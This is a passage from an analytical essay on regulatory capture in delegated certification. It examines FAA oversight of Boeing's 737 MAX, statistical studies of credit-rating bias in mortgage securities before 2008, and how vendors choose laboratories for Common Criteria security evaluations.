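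Understaffing seems to explain some of what went wrong. An earlier audit by the inspector general, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA's oversight of ODA holders often caught minor paperwork errors and missed problems that could endanger an aircraft. Overstretched inspectors would do this with any company. But understaffing does not fully explain why Boeing received so much authority. The international reviewers noted that the FAA had let Boeing accept some of the certification plans, which it did not appear to do widely with other companies. This could reflect favouritism, or Boeing's size and long experience as a delegated organisation.

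### What representatives did not pass on

The House committee documents four matters on which authorized representatives failed to keep the FAA informed. Three concern MCAS: the 2013 decision to play down its novelty, the 10-second simulator result, and the concerns after the June 2016 test flight. At least four representatives knew about the simulator result.

The fourth concerns an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing reported to its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and nobody told the FAA or the airlines. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. Elwell, the FAA's acting head, later explained that safety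 rules did not require the alert, but every MAX had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

The inoperative alert was nominally the least dangerous of the four faults, but it is the clearest evidence against a representative because it involved no judgement about pilots or probabilities. The representative knew that Boeing's aircraft did not conform to a written standard and agreed to let deliveries continue.

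The MCAS cases are harder to interpret. No rule required representatives to report their worries to the FAA, and the House staff concede that not all four cases broke its regulations or guidance. The representatives who asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation raised their doubts with colleagues, who explained them away. If they had been protecting Boeing at the public's expense, they probably would not have put their doubts in writing. The doubts went no further because under ODA they went through the company first, as they would have even if every representative was honest.

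Honest representatives may still have been afraid to go further, and many reported undue pressure in a 2016 Boeing survey. The four cases do not show whether pressure or habit kept these representatives quiet.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The evidence of bias is stronger among the FAA's senior managers than among Boeing's representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several decisions in which managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

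One case concerns the cable that controls the MAX's rudder, which could be cut by fragments from a jet engine that breaks apart. In 1989, fragments from a DC-10's tail engine cut the aircraft's hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997, the FAA warned Boeing in writing that if the 737 got new engines, it would review how well the flight controls were protected. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. In January 2017, an expert panel sided with them, finding that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and a review board supported the panel. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules, and closed the matter. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise,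 including 13 technical experts.

Another case concerns the 787, whose composite wings conduct electricity poorly. Boeing had used copper foil to protect the fuel in the wings from lightning, but in late 2018 it decided the foil was unnecessary. It made about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing was gaming the system, because it could now cite the cost of scrapping the wings. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings early. He said a manufacturer could produce what it liked at its own financial risk, as long as it delivered nothing that the FAA had not approved.

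The 787's lithium batteries caused an earlier dispute. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in steel in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided that no enclosure was needed. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s burned or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet until Boeing enclosed the batteries.

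The battery case is the most persuasive because later events proved the engineer right. No accident has shown who was right about the rudder cable or the foil, and managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who may ask for more protection than a risk justifies. All three decisions favoured Boeing, as one would expect if the managers were captured. But the committee relied partly on whistleblowers, and an engineer whose manager had been too strict with Boeing would have had little reason to write to Congress. Judging whether managers were biased towards Boeing would require knowing how often they overruled specialists in each direction, which nobody seems to have counted.

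These cases are also not evidence against delegation as such, because the specialists and managers in the rudder and foil disputes were all government employees. Even if Congress abolished ODA, those managers could still overrule the specialists.

The FAA's record of enforcement is mixed. By 2015, it had 13 investigations open against Boeing, some of them about employees who had acted for the company when they should have acted for the FAA. The agency settled them in an agreement that took effect in January 2016, while the MAX was still under review. Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms, and promised that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. A fully captured agency would not have demanded that promise, but the payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit that Boeing made over roughly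 the period of the violations.

The FAA became even more lenient in 2015, when it adopted a policy of preferring counselling and training to penalties. By 2019, its aircraft certification office was taking 90% fewer enforcement actions than in 2012. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked. The change could be due to industry influence or to a sincere belief that companies report more problems when they are less afraid of punishment.

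### Four verdicts

The House staff called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". None of the other three reviews went that far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an FAA-commissioned panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, was the first to report. AVweb's *Review Panel* (2019) quotes the panel's conclusion that, with adequate FAA oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The panel added that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work on the MAX was adequate.

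The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent. The Special Committee, which the Secretary of Transportation had appointed, was the most favourable of the inquiries. It called the certification system effective and warned against dismantling delegation.

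| Review | Task | Was the process sound? | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | Technical review for the FAA | No; the certification documents never treated MCAS as one complete function | Acceptable with adequate oversight, which the MAX lacked |
| Special Committee, 2020 | Review of the process, without assigning fault | Yes, with room for improvement | Worth keeping; the FAA chose its level of involvement appropriately |
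| House committee, 2020 | Investigation for Congress | No; an aircraft that met the rules crashed twice | Excessive, and part of a wider pattern of capture |
| Inspector General, 2021 | Audit | The parties followed it, but it had serious gaps | Boeing's ODA structure does not ensure independence |

The verdicts differ partly because the reviewers had different jobs. The Special Committee describes its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and says its mandate was not to find fault. It was not looking for capture, so the lack of any mention of it in its report is very little evidence that none occurred. The House staff were looking for fault and worked for one political party, so their adjectives deserve some caution. But the emails they published are evidence regardless of who collected them, and the Inspector General, who had less reason to take sides, agreed that the representatives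 lacked independence.

Following the process and failing to protect the public are also more compatible than they seem. The Department of Transportation OIG found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft models. Because the MAX was legally a new version of a 1967 design, the FAA examined only what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected. The Special Committee adds that the rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical fault combined with human error, roughly what happened in both crashes. To that extent, the standard was too weak, and an independent certifier might also have passed the aircraft.

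However, the weak standard cannot be the whole explanation. The international panel thought FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known its details. The rules did not prevent this, but nobody had given the specialists those details.

The House staff's finding of capture also only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires deliberate action by the industry. By that test, the best evidence that Boeing had captured the FAA comes from decisions that did not cause the crashes. The dispute over the 787's foil fits fairly well, since Boeing appealed and the FAA changed its mind within a week, but the approval of MCAS fits badly because most of the FAA officials responsible for it did not know what they were approving.

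### Deception and the criminal case

If the FAA did not know what it was approving, that may be because Boeing deceived it. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of the company's technical pilots had misled the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the ability of MCAS to operate at low speed. Boeing admitted this in a deferred prosecution agreement that was meant to end the case.

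Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud, alleging that he had discovered the low-speed change in November 2016 and concealed it from the FAA. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against the company lasted much longer. In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. The department then asked him to drop the case instead, and in November 2025 he did, although he disagreed with the request (Wicho, 2025). In *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, Wicho, a Spanish aviation blogger, judged that Boeing had probably escaped trial for good.

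The outcome partly supports the deception theory. Boeing's admission is strong evidence that the Aircraft Evaluation Group received false information, though companies sometimes make admissions in a settlement to avoid a trial. The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove one man's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A large firm can mislead its certifier without any employee deliberately lying, so the admission and the acquittal could both be right if the people who wrote to the FAA did not fully know what Boeing's engineers had done. This is easy to believe, because Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

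If Boeing's staff did hide the redesign from the FAA's training officials, they presumably expected those officials to object. The criminal case is therefore evidence that this part of the FAA was not captured.

Deception of the FAA does not clear the rest of the system. Boeing's own representatives were acting for the FAA, and several of them knew facts that the FAA lacked. An outside laboratory that received false data could claim to be a victim, but certifiers who work inside a firm share some of its secrets, so when the firm deceives the authority, the certifiers may have failed too.

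Boeing could also deceive the FAA more easily because the FAA asked so little. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign, and a single meeting between its offices might have revealed that the manual was about to omit a system that had just become more powerful. The House committee blames this failure on the lack of any central authority over the whole MAX certification, an explanation that doesn't require a captured official or a dishonest pilot.

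### What an inquiry into one failure cannot show

All four reviews began because two aircraft had crashed. Investigators already knew which system had failed when they read the old emails, so a question about a single sensor stood out as a warning. Engineers on any large project ask hundreds of such questions, and most turn out not to matter. Without comparable records from safe aircraft, it is impossible to say whether Boeing's representatives ignored more warnings on the MAX than certifiers normally do.

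The reviews also cannot show how often delegation works. If an authorized representative had made Boeing change a dangerous part in 2014, there would have been no crash and therefore no hearing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that it examined only Boeing's ODA, so its findings may not apply to other companies that hold one.

The system's overall safety record, which its defenders prefer to cite, is impressive but is weak evidence about delegation. The Special Committee reports that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, and treats this as evidence that certification is effective. But better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduced deaths, and much of the period came before ODA. The 2019 figure cannot show that certification works, because it leaves out the worst recent failure of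 American certification, the two MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines. With about a billion passengers a year, the figure means roughly six deaths, while the MAX crashes killed 346 people in the same American fiscal year.

Comparing delegated work with work the FAA kept would be more informative. If the tasks were similar and the delegated ones later needed more safety corrections, one could blame delegation with some confidence. None of the four reviews made that comparison. It would be difficult because the FAA tries to keep the riskiest tasks for itself, so retained work might look worse even if the FAA did it better. In a fairer test, outside engineers would repeat a random sample of findings from both kinds of task, without knowing who made them or whether the aircraft had been in an accident.

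## Statistical studies of credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings offer evidence that the 737 MAX inquiries could not, because the same few certifiers issued thousands of ratings, on good products as well as bad ones. Most statistical research on these ratings concerns mortgage bonds and related products from the decade before 2008.

### How mortgages became AAA bonds

An investment bank pools many mortgages and sells bonds that pay out what the borrowers pay in. It ranks the bonds in layers called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the layers below it have nothing left. If every bond had an equal claim on the pool, each would be about as risky as the average mortgage. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains that the ranking makes many tranches far safer than the loans behind them.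 About 60% of such products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bonds.

Banks could also repeat the process with a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of loans or bonds that often included the riskier tranches of mortgage pools. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how an agency rated a CDO. The bank sent an outline of the deal to the agency's business manager, who passed it to an analyst. The analyst estimated how likely each asset was to default, how much investors would then recover, and how strongly the defaults were correlated. A computer simulation turned these estimates into a range of possible losses on the pool. To be rated AAA, a tranche had to have an estimated probability of default no higher than that of an AAA corporate bond.

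Several features of this process favoured the bank. It had free access to the agency's software, so it often knew the probable result before it asked for a rating. The pool was often incomplete, so the analyst had to rate a projected version of it. The bank could argue about the assumptions, and if it still disagreed, it could pay a small fee and take the deal to another agency. The agency had a lot to lose if the deal fell through, because it typically charged only for published ratings.

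### Why correlation mattered so much

Suppose a pool holds ten mortgages of $100,000. Each has a 10% chance of default over ten years, and a lender recovers nothing from a default. The junior tranche of $100,000 absorbs the first default, a middle tranche of $200,000 absorbs the next two, and the senior tranche of $700,000 loses money only if at least four borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1.3%.

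Now suppose defaults depend on house prices. If prices hold up, which has a 90% chance of happening, each borrower has a 5.6% chance of default. If they collapse, which has a 10% chance, each borrower has a 50% chance of default. The average mortgage is as risky as before, but the correlation between any two defaults has risen from zero to about 0.2.

| Tranche | Chance of a loss if defaults are independent | Chance of a loss if the correlation is 0.2 |
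|---|---|---|
| Junior (first default) | 65% | 49% |
| Middle (second and third) | 26% | 19% |
| Senior (fourth onwards) | 1.3% | 8.4% |

The senior tranche is now more than six times as likely to lose money. Based on the historical default rates in the rating agency Fitch's own model, its rating would drop from A+ to BB+, which is below investment grade. The junior tranche becomes safer because defaults now cluster, which leaves more periods without any. An analyst can therefore estimate the default risk of every mortgage correctly and still badly misjudge the risk of the tranche that most investors buy.

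CDOs made the problem worse. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each and took from each the tranche that absorbed losses between 6% and 12%. This tranche only just reached BBB−, the lowest investment grade. When they combined the 40 tranches into a new pool, most of the bonds backed by that pool qualified for AAA. The calculation assumed that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another, which is a poor assumption if all the pools contain American mortgages.

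### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) counted every change Moody's made to its ratings of structured products. Moody's made 986 downgrades in 2006, 8,109 in 2007, and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008, downgrading some tranches more than once. AAA tranches accounted for 31% of the downgrades in 2008.

| What backed the tranche | Downgrades in 2007 | Downgrades in 2008, to 22 September |
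|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, including many subprime mortgages | 4,405 | 9,459 |
| First mortgages | 1,342 | 13,015 |
| Other bonds or loans (CDOs) | 1,057 | 8,086 |
| Commercial mortgages | 85 | 257 |
| Everything else | 1,220 | 6,063 |
| Total | 8,109 | 36,880 |

The downgrades were unusually large as well as unusually numerous. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−. In 2002, a very bad year for corporate bonds, Moody's downgraded 30% of them, by an average of 1.8 notches. The average downgrade of a structured product was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. By early 2009, banks and insurers had written off $520 billion, 42% of it from CDOs that held mortgage bonds and similar securities.

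### The case for honest error

The main alternative explanation to capture is that the agencies used bad models. Benmelech and Dlugosz consider this one of the main causes, and the pattern of downgrades supports them. Issuers also paid for ratings of corporate bonds and commercial mortgages, but the downgrades were concentrated in housing, where the models underestimated how closely defaults were linked. The downgrade data end in September 2008, so they would miss later losses on commercial property. Moody's and S&P also mostly agreed with each other, giving the same initial rating to 16,806 of the 23,839 tranches that both rated in one large sample. A shared mistake would explain this agreement, although competing agencies might also copy each other's leniency.

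The agencies said in their defence that they had taken their correlation assumptions from historical data. Those data included no recent nationwide collapse in house prices, and many banks and investors made the same mistake with their own money.

In 2003, the credit risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai warned that common models left out how a shock to the whole economy would hit many borrowers at once. In 2002 and 2003, Moody's had to downgrade many CDOs that held risky corporate bonds, for much the same reason. When CDOs later came to hold large amounts of mortgage securities, Moody's adopted a new method meant to handle the concentration better. Arturo Cifuentes, a structured-finance specialist, told the Senate in 2008 that the new method's assumptions seemed more relaxed than the old ones, though he had done only a rough calculation, which he called inconclusive.

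An agency might neglect such warnings because it is overconfident or because it would lose business by using a stricter model. Researchers cannot tell which reason applies from the total number of downgrades, so the more informative studies look for differences between clients, or between what an agency's model implied and what the agency did.

### Tranches with only one rating

If issuers shop for ratings, bonds with only one rating should do worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on about 30,000 tranches held by 534 CDOs, comparing each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008. After they controlled for year of issue and type of security, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than tranches with three. Among tranches that were first rated AAA, the difference was 13.8 points.

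The result is fragile. Without those adjustments, the pattern reverses, and 13% of tranches with one rating were downgraded, compared with 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. This may be because issuers sought more ratings for complicated products, which were also more likely to fail. But if the number of ratings depends on the product, the adjusted comparison may also reflect differences that the researchers could not measure. The AAA result is also not statistically significant when the comparison is with tranches that had two ratings instead of three.

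Prices provide some independent support. Among lower-rated mortgage tranches, according to He and colleagues, investors demanded yields about 7% higher on those with one rating than on similar ones with three. (The difference is relative, so a 2% yield spread would become about 2.14%.) Investors evidently suspected that the missing ratings were unfavorable.

Issuers shopping for ratings can also take advantage of a bad model. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In December 2005, after revising its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on watch, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. This could have happened without S&P favouring anyone, because issuers who could run the software knew that its model was lenient and could choose S&P for that reason.

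Shopping for a single rating cannot explain much of the collapse, though, because only 238 of the 4,938 downgraded tranches in the sample, or about 5%, had just one rating. Issuers could still have gotten better ratings from two or three agencies by threatening to drop one, but a count of published ratings would not show that.

### Departures from the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang avoided the problem of bad models by using an agency's own model as the benchmark. They obtained data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the share that the model would have rated AAA with the share that actually received the rating, and called the difference the "adjustment". The actual share was larger in 84% of the deals, and the average adjustment across all the deals was 12.1 percentage points.

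Griffin and Tang found that the obvious reasons that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the bonds, did not explain the adjustments. The best predictor was how poorly the deal did in the model. For the fifth of deals with the lowest results, the model implied an AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, about 85% of the deal was rated AAA, with almost no adjustment.

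This pattern is hard to explain as an innocent correction of the model, because analysts did not reduce the AAA share where the model's figure was highest. They should have done so if they distrusted a model that gave such different answers for deals they considered similar, and were moving extreme results towards the average. The deals with larger adjustments also later suffered worse downgrades, so whatever the analysts thought they knew was not useful. The published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports that the adjustments added increasingly large amounts of AAA debt.

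The agency also departed from its stated standard for AAA. Before April 2007, more than 90% of AAA tranches met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. This raised the AAA share of the average deal by less, about 2.7 percentage points. Because the practice covered nearly every deal and then changed quickly, it looks more like a general policy than a favour to particular clients. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

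Flaws in the model cannot account for these results, because they would not explain why an agency ignored it. Nor can the claim that the housing boom misled everyone, unless analysts had grounds for optimism that they kept out of the model. The results do not establish the analysts' motive. They might have been pleasing clients, or they might sincerely have believed that most CDOs ought to look much the same.

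A second study by Griffin and Tang, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, gives more direct evidence about motive by comparing two teams at one agency, both using the same model. The ratings team dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored deals after the sale. The study examined 355 CDOs for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the rating. On average, the surveillance team assumed a default correlation 15% higher than the ratings team had. It judged the assets at least a notch worse in 37% of the deals, and at least a notch better in only 10%.

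The gap does not seem to come from changes in the assets or a worsening mortgage market between the two reports. It remained in deals whose pools were complete, or nearly so, when they got their ratings. The gap in correlation was about as large when the reports were less than three months apart as when they were three to six months apart, and both gaps appeared before 2007. The surveillance team's figures also predicted later downgrades better than the ratings team's, although the ratings team reportedly had higher pay and more staff. By the stricter figures, about 20% of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

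This is probably the best evidence that contact with clients affected ratings, because the firm, the model and most of the assets stayed the same. But the effect was modest. Each one-unit increase in the agency's correlation measure roughly doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, but the average gap between the teams was only 0.116 units, which implies about 9% higher odds. The pool's contents mattered far more than which team assessed it, since CDOs that held mortgage bonds and similar securities had 19 times the odds of otherwise similar CDOs of corporate debt.

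### Large issuers and loyal clients

Jie He and colleagues tested whether rating agencies favoured large issuers, using data on more than 65,000 tranches of American mortgage bonds issued between 2000 and 2006. They could not see everything the agencies knew about the loans, so they also used bond prices to infer what investors thought of the ratings. If investors paid less for a large issuer's AAA bond than for a small issuer's, they presumably considered the large issuer's rating less reliable.

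The table compares an issuer that had 10% of the market with a very small one at the height of the boom. The last column shows the gap that remains after the researchers control for permanent differences between issuers, such as reputation.

| Outcome for the large issuer | Without controls for each issuer | With controls for each issuer |
|---|---|---|
| AAA share of the deal | 1.5 to 2 points larger | No reliable difference |
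| Yield spread on AAA tranches | 13% higher | 10% higher |
| Yield spread on lower tranches | 10% higher | 17% higher |
| Fall in price of AAA tranches by April 2009 | 10 points more | No reliable difference |
| Fall in price of lower tranches by April 2009 | 11 points more | Still larger |

The higher yields are the strongest result. They appeared only in the boom years, which fits the prediction that agencies are most lenient when business is best. The other results are weaker, though the controls may be too strict, because the same few firms dominated the market every year and their sizes changed little.

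Investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' bonds because they worried about them, but they may not have suspected favours from the agencies. Large issuers put more loans from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada into their pools, and investors may have noticed risks there that the agencies honestly missed. Investors may also have doubted the issuers themselves. The six largest issuers of 2006, including Countrywide and Lehman Brothers, all failed in the crisis, though He and colleagues controlled for the issuers' credit ratings in some of their tests.

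Investors who suspected a problem greatly underestimated it. The premium for a large issuer's AAA bond was about 0.15 percentage points a year, or less than one percentage point over the average bond's expected life of 5.6 years. The extra fall in price was about ten percentage points. Prices in April 2009 were probably lower than the eventual losses justified, but the gap is still wide.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, improved on the use of issuer size by measuring how much business each issuer gave each agency. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America had S&P rate 76% more structured debt than Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies equal amounts. Such differences let researchers compare how several agencies treated the same issuer. Of the 672 deals in the main sample, 620 were European, so the study provides little direct evidence about American mortgage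 bonds.

Efing and Hau compared whole deals by converting each tranche's rating into the yield that investors typically demanded for it and averaging these yields across the deal, so better ratings give a lower number. They controlled for overdue loans, insurance and other signs of risk. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the agency's ratings of that issuer's deals were 41% better on this measure. The absolute difference was small, about 4 basis points from an average of 10. The effect was more than twice as strong in 2004–2006, and it was stronger for deals with more tranches.

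Efing and Hau found that Moody's rated 33% of a deal below AAA on average, but only 26% for the tenth of clients that brought it the most business. Better loans do not seem to explain these favourable ratings, because in the deals for which Efing and Hau had data, those clients' loan pools had slightly more overdue loans than average.

The harder objection is that the causation may run the other way. If issuers keep returning to the agency whose model suits them, as Pagano and Volpin warned, ratings and business will rise together even if the agency does them no favours. Controlling for the issuer and for agencies that are lenient to everyone does not rule this out. Efing and Hau measured business over the six months before and after each deal, and got similar results when they counted only the months after it. But issuers could be giving an agency more business as a reward for a good rating.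 The stronger effect in complex deals doesn't establish the direction of causation either, because issuers also gain more from shopping for ratings when products are complex.

If researchers have measured the risk of the bonds well, a correlation between the business a client gives an agency and the ratings the client's bonds receive can show that something other than risk is affecting the ratings. It leaves open whether the agency changed its judgement to keep the client or the client chose the agency whose judgement it liked. Investors are misled in both cases, but stricter rules for analysts would help only in the first.

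### Fees for other services

Most researchers have had to estimate fees from the amount of debt an issuer sells. Since 2010, however, India has required rating agencies to disclose what share of their income from each issuer comes from services other than ratings, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) uses these disclosures to study about 7,000 companies between 2010 and 2015. When a company had ratings from several agencies in the same year, an agency that also sold it other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than the others did. The difference was larger when the fees for those services were higher.

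Companies that bought other services from the agency rating them had a default rate about one percentage point higher than others with the same rating, compared with an average of 3.8%. Their higher ratings were probably undeserved. An agency that advises a company may learn good things about it that other agencies don't know, but if that explained the higher ratings, these companies should have defaulted no more often than the others.

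This result is good evidence against hidden quality, but it does not rule out selection. Companies that an agency overrated by honest mistake might later hire it as a consultant, and they too would default more often than their ratings implied. Baghai and Becker admit they cannot exclude this possibility but find it implausible. They also found that past payments predicted current ratings better than current payments did. This suggests that the money often came first, though they had few years of data.

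The study covers ordinary corporate debt in India, so it cannot show what happened to American mortgage bonds. It does show that the problem continued after the crisis and is not limited to complex products. By 2014, the parents of S&P, Moody's and Fitch each owned at least half of one of the Indian agencies.

Such comparisons are harder for private ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and selected investors. Some bonds in American insurers' portfolios carry these ratings. An insurer needs less capital to hold a highly rated bond, so the buyer as well as the seller may welcome a generous rating. Outsiders cannot easily see where agencies disagree. Many of the bonds also rarely trade, so their yields and prices are less useful than those He and colleagues used. A regulator could still measure any bias with a back-check, in which it rates a random sample of the bonds itself.

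### Moody's after its stock listing

Dun & Bradstreet spun off Moody's as a separate listed company in October 2000. Moody's could then tie its managers' pay more directly to its own profits. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds with S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's was stricter than S&P by an average of 0.30 notches between 1995 and 1999, but more generous by an average of 0.29 notches between 2001 and 2005.

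Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in their quality cannot easily explain the swing. A housing boom is not a good explanation either, since these were corporate bonds. Kedia and colleagues found no sign that S&P had become stricter, and Moody's ratings became less accurate at predicting default. The swing was larger for companies that also issued a lot of structured debt and so had more business to offer.

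Something other than the listing could have caused the swing at Moody's around 2000. Fitch was expanding at the time and putting pressure on both of its larger rivals, but the swing also appeared in industries where competition from Fitch had hardly changed. Moody's showed no sign of loosening its ratings before the listing, and the chief executive who led it afterwards had been a senior manager there since 1996. Still, the listing was one event at one company, and no statistical test can rule out every other change around the same time.

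Issuers paid Moody's both before and after the listing, so the study is not evidence about who should pay. It suggests that an agency with the same source of income can reach different verdicts depending on how strongly its managers are rewarded for increasing that income. A rule about fees may therefore miss much of the pressure on delegated certifiers, because bonuses and promotions can also create it.

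### How much bias could explain

The rating favours that researchers can tie most closely to money are small. Buying consulting raised an Indian company's rating by about 0.3 notches, and Moody's stock market listing added about 0.6 notches, while the average downgrade of a structured product in 2008 was 5.6 notches. Even if both effects applied to mortgage bonds and could be added together, they would account for less than a fifth of that downgrade.

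Most of these studies measure only relative favours, comparing a large client with a small one or one agency with another, so they do not show that capture had little to do with the collapse. If an agency had become equally lenient towards everyone to protect its market share, a comparison between its clients would not detect it. Efing and Hau acknowledge this limit, and do not assume that issuers who brought less business received accurate ratings.

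Griffin and Tang's first study is the exception, since it measures ratings against a fixed standard, and it found a much larger gap: the eight notches from AAA to BBB. But it provides the least evidence about why the agency departed from its standard. The evidence is therefore strongest for small favours to valuable clients, and for large departures from the agency's own rules whose motive is uncertain. If those departures were also meant to win business, capture did far more damage than the studies of individual clients suggest.

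## Independent tests of products certified under Common Criteria

Security certificates are easier to check than credit ratings, because anyone can buy a certified product and try to break into it. Researchers could judge most credit ratings only by waiting to see which bonds failed. Academics and small security firms have done such tests on several products that passed evaluation under the Common Criteria.

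A successful attack does not show that the laboratory was lenient. The vendor may have left the weak part out of the evaluation, or the attack may rely on a technique that nobody knew at the time. Capture is a plausible explanation only if a strict laboratory would have found the flaw, and even then the laboratory may just have been careless.

### How an evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product, lists the threats it should resist and sets the limits of what the laboratory will examine. The vendor can write the target from scratch or adapt a protection profile, a shared template for one type of product, such as smart cards or firewalls. It then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and hands over the target and evidence that the product meets it. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities,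 as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), then reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

Certification under Common Criteria takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). The certificate is usually valid for five years.

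The security target gives the vendor a lot of control over how hard the test will be. Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks, a configuration that Anderson and Fuloria considered useful for little except connecting to a server. The evaluation of a network camera assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. A laboratory can evaluate such a target honestly and still produce a certificate that is nearly useless to the buyer.

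Protection profiles could limit this freedom, but anyone could write one and have a laboratory of their choice approve it. By 2007 there were 26 for smart cards alone, according to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter from Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. Anderson found that profiles varied widely in quality. One for cash machines contained clip art, omitted any security policy and missed many problems that were already well known. A German profile for the cards that doctors use to log on to hospital computers called for the same level of assurance but covered the possible attacks in detail.

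### Assurance levels and the choice of country

The seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) describe how thoroughly the laboratory must check a product. A plus sign after the number means the vendor has added some stricter requirements. The table gives the standard's description of each level and the number of products at that level in a 2007 listing from Route Fifty's *Under attack*.

| Level | Description in the standard | Products listed |
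|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 2 |

A high assurance level means only that the laboratory examined the product's claims more rigorously, not that the product is secure. According to Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, even the top levels did not require anyone to search the code for bugs. They required a close match between the code and its specification, so a buyer could trust the specification but not the code.

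At the time, every participating country accepted certificates up to EAL4 from all the others. This spared vendors repeat evaluations of the same product, but it let them choose among countries as well as laboratories. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that some foreign laboratories were "making a fortune" because they were easier than American ones. Shapiro said that observers had seen vendors who could not get what they wanted from one evaluator "walking down the street" to another.

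Neither critic named a vendor or a laboratory, so their remarks are evidence that vendors had a reputation for shopping around more than evidence of how often they did it. Vendors can also have innocent reasons to use foreign laboratories. In GCN's *Mary Ann Davidson*, an interview with Oracle's chief security officer, Davidson says that vendors generally choose laboratories on expertise and cost, and that Oracle mostly used British and German ones because they knew its software best. A vendor looking for leniency could give the same explanation, and familiarity with a client's product is also one of the milder ways a laboratory can become captured.

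Shopping for a security certificate is simpler than shopping for a bond rating because a vendor needs only one pass, while a bond issuer may want two or three good ratings. Buyers may also never hear about an evaluation that the vendor abandons.

### When government engineers did the work

The earlier American system, in which National Security Agency engineers did the evaluations, gave vendors no such choice. Anderson describes the vendor in this system as "the supplicant at the gate". The system ran from 1985 to 2000 under a standard known as the Orange Book, and taxpayers paid for it. The government was also the main customer, so it would suffer if its evaluators missed a flaw.

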